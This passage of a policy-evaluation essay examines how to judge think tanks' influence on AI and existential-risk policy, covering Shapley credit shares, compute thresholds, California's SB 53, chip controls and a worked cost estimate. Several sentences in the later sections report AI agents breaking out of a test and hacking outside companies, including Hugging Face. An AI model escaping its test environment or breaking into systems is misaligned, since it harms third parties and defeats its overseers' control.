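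To study the successes, Grossmann and his assistants went through 85 books and reports on the history of American policy and recorded whom the authors credited for each major change. They collected 726 explanations, which named 676 people and organisations. A later paper, *Interest group influence on US policy change*, drew on 268 histories of 14 policy areas. Historians credited interest groups in 385 (49%) of the 790 major changes between 1945 and 2004.

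That is not the rate at which research changes policy, because the credit most often went to advocacy organisations for lobbying and general support, and research would account for only some of the rest. Historians may also overlook a quiet adviser, or credit a group whose absence would have made no difference. But somebody could reread the sources to estimate the rate for research. *Judicial Contributions to US National Policy Change since 1945* (Grossmann and Swedlow, 2022) has already used 268 such histories to assess how much courts contributed.

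### Dividing the credit

Several organisations can each be telling the truth when they say that a law would have failed without them. John Hamre, who ran a large Washington think tank, compared claims of policy influence to a celebrity paternity dispute in which several men said they were the father, except that policy has no DNA test. On Think Tanks repeats the comparison, but it is misleading in one respect, because a child has only one biological father.

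Suppose a licensing law will pass only if it has a centre's draft, a scientific academy's endorsement and a campaign group's pressure. Each then has a counterfactual effect of 100%, and the three effects add up to 300%. Now suppose that two centres write equally good drafts and the ministry needs only one. If either centre had done nothing, the law would still have passed, so each has an effect of 0%, even though there would be no law if neither had written a draft.

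The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the credit so that it always adds up to 100%. Imagine the organisations joining the effort one at a time, and give the credit to whichever one turns failure into success. Then average over every possible order. With three necessary groups, the last to join always gets the credit, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. With two interchangeable centres, the first to join gets the credit, so each gets a half. In general, for *n* organisations, the share of organisation *i* is:

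**share of *i* = sum over all groups S that exclude *i* of [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]**

*s* is the number of organisations in the group S, and *v* is the value of what a group can achieve, which here is 1 if the law passes and 0 if it fails. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

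| What the law needs | Effect of removing one organisation | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 100% for each | A third each |
| Either of two centres | 0% for each | Half each |
| A centre's draft and either of two campaigns | 100% for the centre, 0% for each campaign | Two-thirds for the centre, a sixth for each campaign |

The figure a funder should use depends on the decision. If one of the two interchangeable centres already has enough money, paying for the other achieves nothing, so its Shapley share of a half would be misleading. But counterfactual effects can mislead funders who act separately. Suppose the law is worth £3 million and each of three necessary groups costs £2 million. Each funder expects to gain £3 million for £2 million, yet together they spend £6 million. Each group's Shapley share is only £1 million, which is less than the group costs. However, once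 two funders have paid and cannot recover their money, the third should pay as well, because £2 million will then secure the whole £3 million.

Shapley values still require counterfactuals, because the assessor has to judge what every possible combination of organisations would have achieved. There are eight combinations for three organisations and 1,024 for ten. The shares also depend on whom the assessor includes. If the minister was necessary too, each of the three organisations gets a quarter of the credit instead of a third. If one of the three then splits into two organisations that are both necessary, the two together get two-fifths. An assessor can calculate whether a think tank deserves 10%, 20% or 75% of the credit for a policy, but the figure will be only as reliable as these judgements.

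### Bringing a policy forward

Often the most plausible claim is that a centre made a policy happen sooner. A few years can matter a great deal if the danger is already present, though On Think Tanks mentions this kind of influence almost as a second-best result.

Suppose the licensing law passes in 2027 and would have passed in 2030 without the centre's work. Suppose also that licensing reduces the chance of a serious laboratory accident from 2% a year to 1%. The centre can claim three years of that reduction, or 0.03 accidents prevented on average. If it claimed the first 20 years of the law's effects, the figure would be 0.20, nearly seven times as much.

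Nobody knows the alternative date, so the assessor should consider several. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that the law would have come two years later, a 30% chance that it would have come six years later, and a 20% chance that it would not have come within 20 years. The expected gain is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.8 years. More than half of this comes from the last and least likely case, so a centre claiming a large gain needs evidence on that case in particular. Useful evidence would be that similar countries without such a centre still have no law, or that nobody else had a draft ready. If three groups were all necessary to the earlier date, the Shapley share of each would be about 2.3 years.

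### Campaign money as a rival cause

By 2026, anyone assessing influence on American AI policy also had to consider election spending. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates of both parties in that election cycle. One group, the Guardrails Alliance, had raised $11.7 million. Much of the money on both sides goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

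The largest committee on the other side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. It had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First, a pro-regulation group backed by Anthropic, called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

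If Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, there will be several new possible explanations besides the work of a centre that proposed it years earlier. Campaign spending may have helped to elect the law's supporters or frightened its opponents. Hashim and Irwin attribute Leading the Future's difficulties above all to recent incidents involving rogue AI and to voters who want regulation. Those would also be reasons for Congress to act. A centre's good proposal may also fail because an opponent outspent its supporters.

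The effect of the money is uncertain. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores in a New York race, and he lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test would be whether candidates who took the industry's money lost, and whether people clearly understood the money to be a central reason. That understanding matters because politicians who believe that the money made a colleague lose a seat may change their votes, even if they are wrong about the cause.

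This wave of campaign spending came after Biden's 2023 executive order and so cannot explain it, which makes it easier to separate these causes for older policies. For newer ones, campaign money explains votes well but technical clauses poorly. The votes and the clause may still have the same source, because some donors pay for both research and campaigns. A funder that does so should not count one law as a success for both grants.

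### Studies to set up in advance

A centre can collect much better evidence if it plans to do so before the decision. The cheapest method is to register predictions. Before starting work on licensing, the centre could ask ten outside experts how likely the government is to require licences by the end of 2029, first if the centre goes ahead and then if it does not. If the average answers are 35% and 25%, the experts expect the centre's work to raise the probability by 10 percentage points. The centre should deposit the answers, with the exact wording of the question, where it cannot edit them.

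Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can check the 10 points directly. But if the centre does this for 20 policies, an assessor can see whether events that the experts called 35% likely happened about 35% of the time. The adoption study of American cities is a useful precedent, for which DellaVigna and colleagues collected forecasts through a ten-minute online survey, *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (2022). On average, forecasters expected cities to adopt 32% of the new designs, close to the actual 27%. But they expected existing letters to have an advantage of only 11 points, and the actual advantage was 55. Experts may therefore predict fairly well how often policy will change but misjudge the reasons.

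Staggered briefings come closer to an experiment. A centre that plans to brief 60 legislators' offices could choose 30 by lot to brief in the spring, compare the two groups in the summer, and brief the other 30 in the autumn. As in Brazil, it should compare offices by whether it invited them, not by whether they attended. Every office is still offered the briefing, though an urgent warning should go to all of them at once. The centre can also immediately brief the few committee chairs who matter most and leave them out of the comparison.

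Sixty offices are too few to detect a change in policy. If 30% of offices would support licensing without a briefing, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about plus or minus 23 points, more than twice the effect in Brazil. The centre could look for larger and earlier effects, such as whether staff can describe the proposal or have asked a minister about it. Alternatively, several centres could pool their results, and a funder that supports many of them is well placed to organise this. Staff in different offices also talk to each other, so some in the autumn group may hear the arguments early, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

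An independent outsider can then interview officials to gather information that isn't in the numbers. The centre should agree the questions and dates before anyone knows the outcome, and not tell the interviewer which offices it has briefed. The interviewer should include officials who had no contact with the centre. DellaVigna and colleagues did something similar when they asked two groups what would help cities to adopt successful designs. One group was staff responsible for 25 trials whose successful designs the city had not adopted, and the other was 45 policymakers who had taken no part in the trials. Both groups thought it important for leaders to make adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options. For a licensing law, the interviewer could ask each official, separately and before the vote, when the government would act if no outside organisation pressed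 for it. The answers would give the assessor a range of alternative dates that nobody had adjusted to fit the result.

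## Judging whether the influence lasted, reduced risk and was worth its cost

If an assessor concludes that a centre helped to get a law passed, or got it passed three years early, a funder would still want to know how long the law lasted, whether it made anyone safer, and what else the money could have bought. Compute thresholds are a good test case for the first two questions, because several governments have adopted one since 2023 and some of those rules are no longer in force.

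### Compute thresholds after adoption

President Biden's executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The Commerce Department used it to demand reports from companies, and in September 2024 proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A second American threshold was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework in its last week, restricting exports of the most powerful models. The framework used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify these "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped it about three weeks after that paper came out.

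The 10^26 threshold survived in state law. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener put it into SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them and be able to shut them down. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a threshold based on size and cost could miss dangerous smaller models. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which kept the same threshold. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has one too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws because all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

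| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Its duties for these models began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, plus a minimum training cost | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
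| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

In this small sample, statutes last longer than executive orders, as expected, since a president can revoke an order quickly. But passing a statute usually requires more concessions. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. State laws could also be overturned, as Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge them.

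A centre that helped choose the figure in Biden's order could reasonably claim some credit for SB 53 too. Wiener's first bill came out less than four months after the order and used the same figure, so he or his advisers probably copied it. The centre's share of the credit would be small, because many other people then had to decide to keep the figure.

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto has a more direct claim to have influenced SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July 2025 that the bill's new provisions drew on the group's recommendations, and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also states that the law built on them. But both politicians had an interest in crediting the group. Newsom had chosen the experts himself, and Wiener, who had just lost a bill to Newsom's veto,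 had good reason to present the next one as the idea of the governor's own experts. Wiener may have used the group's report tactically, to get Newsom's signature, and also learned from it.

Failures can also be temporary. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to work on new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a revival of parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include mandatory independent testing and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. An assessor judging SB 1047's supporters in 2025 would have recorded a defeat. By November 2026 the bill looked more like a draft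 that could be revived once Kingdon's policy window opened, though the legislature still has to act on the recommendations.

### The chip controls after 2022

The Biden administration tightened its October 2022 export controls on China in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip well above the 2022 limit, in return for a 25% cut. The Commerce Department wrote this into its licensing rules in January 2026.

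The controls were still in force, with the same structure of limits and licences, but the government had begun to allow sales that they were meant to stop. A centre that claims some credit for the 2022 rule should claim less for the period after December 2025. Senator Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the bill to give American customers priority, but Congress left it out of that year's defence act.

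The evidence on whether the controls worked is mixed, even for the years when governments enforced them most strictly. The 2022 rule limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made a version for China, the H800, with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek bought about 2,000 of them and used them to train DeepSeek-V3, which surprised American competitors at the end of 2024. The second version of the rule had banned the H800 by then, but a year too late to prevent this. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious wish to flatter American policy, so his complaint is good evidence that the embargo hurt DeepSeek.

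Slowing a Chinese company is also only a step towards the outcome an existential-risk centre wants. If the controls gave American companies a longer lead, those companies might have used the time to be more careful, or they might have gone faster. An assessor would need evidence of how they used the lead.

### What the threshold misses

A compute threshold is meant to pick out the models most likely to be dangerous. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, cites an Anthropic employee as saying that the figure includes the later stages of training, so the company did not get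 below 10^26 by leaving them out.

A threshold at 10^26 operations misses models that it was surely meant to catch, because developers have learned to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the three years after Biden's order, the improvement would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times, and a developer could match a 10^26 model of late 2023 with about 5 × 10^23 operations. CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on security, forecast that the cost of any given level of capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At either rate, a fixed threshold would become obsolete while an ordinary law was still in force.

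The 10^26 threshold still covers the largest models. Our World in Data cites an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A LessWrong commenter points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Fable and Mythos, could also be above 10^26 without contradicting Kaplan. But these are outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan thinks such estimates of Claude's training compute are typically too high. About half of the notable models in the same database have no figure. A regulator that depends on public information therefore could not tell which models its rule covers.

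In California, the consequences depend on the duty. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the 10^26 threshold. If Fable is above it, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework. The law also requires a separate report when a company releases a new frontier model, but a Claude model below the threshold would not need one, however capable it was. If Anthropic publishes the same information anyway, an assessor should also record that the law changed nothing for that model.

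Some researchers and policymakers foresaw this problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), whose corresponding author was Lennart Heim at GovAI, advised regulators to use compute only as a first filter, update the figure and add other measures. Biden's order called for the commerce secretary to replace its figure with better criteria and keep revising them. The EU Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate models that fall below it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a way to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing compute with another measure. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

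The researchers disagreed about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, warned that regulators would have to raise any fixed threshold or cope with a large number of models above it. Kumar and Manning, one of them at GovAI, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Kaplan's disclosure supports lowering the threshold. Both positions can be right, because companies are spending more on compute every year while dangerous abilities are taking less compute to achieve. The threshold should go up if its purpose is to spare small developers the paperwork and down if its purpose is to catch dangerous models, though a lower threshold would also catch a great many harmless ones.

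Other triggers have faults too. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. They found that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, but it could still miss a cheap and capable model. A trigger based on a company's total spending would cover Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It would miss a small company that copied Anthropic's methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using a model's score at predicting text, measured before the final stages of training. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three Claude models with almost the same score got 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's index of capabilities,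 because their later training differed. The British government's AI Security Institute also found, in tests reported in *More compute, more capability*, that even a finished model can do more when its user pays for more computation.

A centre that helped to establish compute thresholds can probably claim to have helped supply a useful filter, but one that goes out of date quickly. Its claim would be stronger if it had also worked to get the thresholds revised, though that work is less interesting than getting them adopted and earns less credit.

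### Whether the law did its job

Besides covering the right models, SB 53 is meant to inform policymakers. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, but the damage may come first if they wait. The law is supposed to help by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which officials can then check. An assessor can therefore ask what the state learned in the first year that it would not have known otherwise.

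The most prominent test of SB 53 went badly. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that this did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law mostly reserves that category for events involving death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe. For someone worried about existential risk, an escape that hurt nobody is close to the ideal warning, yet the law did not require anyone to report it. Wiener now thinks the state should have kept his original draft, and although he is defending his own work, the case supports him.

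*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) is a joint product of GovAI researchers and the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Ziosi's dozen co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was one of the leaders of Newsom's first expert group. These people know the law well, but several have a stake in its reputation. An assessor who wanted to know whether SB 53 reduced risk should also ask people who had no part in it, and should ask the companies which release they delayed, which safeguard they added, and whether the law or their own policy was the reason.

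Nobody can observe a fall in the probability of human extinction, so the best available substitute is to measure changes in conduct that would plausibly matter if the danger is real. For the imaginary centre that wants governments to license virus research, that might be the number of laboratories that stopped a risky experiment or moved it to a safer building. If every laboratory got a licence without changing anything, the law did not make the research safer.

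### Influence that may have increased the risk

A centre can have a large effect that increases risk. The most serious charge of this kind concerns Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which also helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety. According to this argument, ambitious people read in the book that AI could become the most powerful technology in history and that whoever built it first would matter enormously, and some of them responded by founding companies to build it.

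OpenAI's founding is the strongest evidence for critics who say Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did harm. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book in August 2014 and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. The order of events fits the critics' account, and the motive in Altman's email is close to the one they describe.

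Bostrom's book came too late to have caused DeepMind's founding or its sale to Google. The founders started the company in 2010, four years before the book came out, and Google bought it in January 2014. The broader community may still bear some responsibility. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, with helping DeepMind get funded and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted AI development to stop, so his remark shouldn't be taken entirely at face value. It also suggests that Bostrom was not the decisive influence, since Yudkowsky had been making similar arguments for more than a decade.

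Anthropic is harder to classify. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, largely out of concern for safety, and Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER, led its first big funding round. Forlini reports that many followers of effective altruism have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe in both AI's promise and its danger. Having more safety researchers inside these companies is a success for the centres if it makes the companies more careful, but it may be a failure if the researchers mainly help to build better products and reassure regulators.

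One good reply is that companies would have raced to build AI anyway. Researchers had shown in 2012 that large neural networks could beat older methods at recognising images, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were already hiring the leading experts before *Superintelligence* came out. On this view, OpenAI brought some advances forward by a year or two at most. Another good reply is that a company whose founders worry about catastrophe may behave better than the company that would have taken its place. The first reply seems stronger to anyone who thinks money and computing power drive progress. The second depends on how the companies have behaved, and the incidents of 2026 do not support it.

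This evidence can't settle whether the book did more good than harm, but an assessor can at least apply the same standard to both. A university that credits Bostrom with catalysing $115 million of spending on AI risk, based on one funder's testimony, can't dismiss similar testimony from the founders of OpenAI. If the book gets a tenth of the credit for the grants, it should probably also get some of the blame for OpenAI.

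### The 2026 backlash in Washington

In September 2026 several officials in the Trump administration publicly criticised effective altruism. Forlini quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and an under-secretary, Emil Michael, who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Other critics targeted safety organisations. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued that allies of Anthropic backed supposedly independent groups. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a system in which companies commission safety tests, safety groups interpret the alarming results, donors subsidise journalists to report them, and the resulting fear gives the same groups more power.

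Some people in the field could take this as a sign of influence, since officials seldom attack a movement that nobody listens to. Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation were trying to discredit worries about AI before they led to laws, which would imply that the opponents thought such laws were possible.

Attacks on effective altruism are still weak evidence of its influence, because the movement is an easy target whether or not it has any. A 2024 survey found its members to be 70% left-leaning, 75% white and 32 years old on average, and few voters had heard of it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military, which sounds more like a quarrel with the companies that supply the Pentagon than with any think tank. The Foundation for Freedom Online maps who funds and employs whom, but it doesn't identify a decision that these ties changed.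 The Oxford and Cambridge case studies don't identify a changed decision either.

There is better reason to think the backlash reduces influence, at least in Washington. A Republican office that took a fellow in 2024 may hesitate in 2027 if the names of the fellowship's donors have become an insult. Officials who agree with a centre may stop citing it. More seriously, a policy associated with one party tends to last only until the other wins, as Biden's order did. Newsom attacked Trump in the second paragraph of his November 2026 announcement, which may help a bill in Sacramento but make a similar one harder to pass in Congress.

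The public has moved the other way. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. But AI agents were breaking into companies' systems during the same months, which would have alarmed people whatever either side did. Public alarm also doesn't guarantee access to the officials who write the rules.

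An assessor could measure the backlash's effect on access quite easily over the next year or two by tracking three things: how many Republican offices take fellows, how often Republican committee chairs call a centre's staff as witnesses, and what share of a centre's recommendations federal agencies adopt. If these fall after September 2026 for centres with ties to effective altruism but hold steady for similar centres without such ties, the backlash did real damage to access.

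### How funders judge these grants

Funders have to decide before most of this evidence exists. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience largely for its access to British officials and its record of advising them on extreme risks. This is a sensible basis for a forecast, since officials are more likely to listen to a think tank they already consult. But most of this evidence shows uptake, in the sense used here, so a donor who relies on the recommendation is assuming that the advice was good and that the government would not have got it elsewhere.

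In 2021, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, examined a number of organisations that work on long-term risks, including CSER, CSET, ALLFED and the parliamentary group for future generations. He wanted to learn whether their impact could be estimated the way it is for health charities, and he listed the questions that someone would have to answer to put a number on each one's impact. He ended without estimates that he could use to rank the organisations, because he could not resolve the main uncertainties or convert such different kinds of work into a common unit. He also warned readers not to base real decisions on the evaluations as they stood.

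Open Philanthropy argued for accepting the uncertainty. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He thought a funder could reasonably back a project with a 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. He argued that a funder that insisted on strong evidence for every grant would miss projects like this one.

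The argument is arithmetically sound, but it makes failure almost uninformative, so a bad funder could use it to excuse poor results for a long time. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants and believes that each has a 10% chance of a large success. If the funder is right, there is a 12% chance that all 20 fail. If the real chance per grant is only 1%, that figure rises to 82%. Twenty failures are therefore nearly seven times as likely if the chance is 1% as if it is 10%, which should make the funder much less confident in the 10% estimate but doesn't prove it wrong.

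A funder can also overrate its own record after a major success by taking full credit for something others helped achieve, such as the Nunn-Lugar law, and disregarding its failures.

### A worked estimate

The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. A funder gives a centre $2 million. The grant makes a government 5 percentage points more likely to adopt a certain policy. If the government adopts it, the policy cuts the yearly risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points for five years.

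The policy would remove 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 percentage points of risk if adopted. The grant raises the chance of adoption by 5 percentage points, so its expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025 percentage points. Dividing $2 million by 0.00025 gives a cost of $8 billion per percentage point of risk removed.

Each of the difficulties described above changes one of these numbers.

| Change to the estimate | Cost per percentage point |
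|---|---|
| No change | $8 billion |
| The grant raises the chance of adoption by half a point instead of five | $80 billion |
| The policy lasts 15 months instead of five years | $32 billion |
| The rule covers models that carry only half of the risk | $16 billion |
| There is a one-in-five chance that the policy adds as much risk as it was meant to remove | about $13 billion |
| All four changes together | about $1.1 trillion |

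These changes are all plausible. Biden's order lasted roughly fifteen months, and half a point may be too high for a centre when three other organisations were making the same proposal. The five years would also be shorter if the centre only brought a policy forward by a year or two. If other funders paid for the same work, their grants should be added to the $2 million.

Whether $8 billion is a good price depends on what else the money could do. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. At $8 billion the grant costs about $100 per expected death prevented, and at $80 billion about $1,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000. At $1.1 trillion the grant costs around $13,000 per expected death prevented, which is more than the health charities. Someone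 who also counts all the people who might live in future would still consider the grant far better value. Nobody has evidence for the 0.001 either, and if the true figure were a hundred times smaller, even the most favourable version would cost about $10,000 per expected death prevented.

So the final number is of little use for deciding whether to fund work on existential risk at all. It is more useful for choosing between two centres that want the same policy, because the policy would have the same effect on risk whichever centre got it adopted. If each centre would spend $2 million, one that can raise the chance of adoption by 5 percentage points costs $400,000 a point, and one that can raise it by half a point costs $4 million a point. Evidence from drafts, dates and officials can help to estimate such differences. Any forecasts that the funder registers in advance should include how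 long it expects the policy to last.
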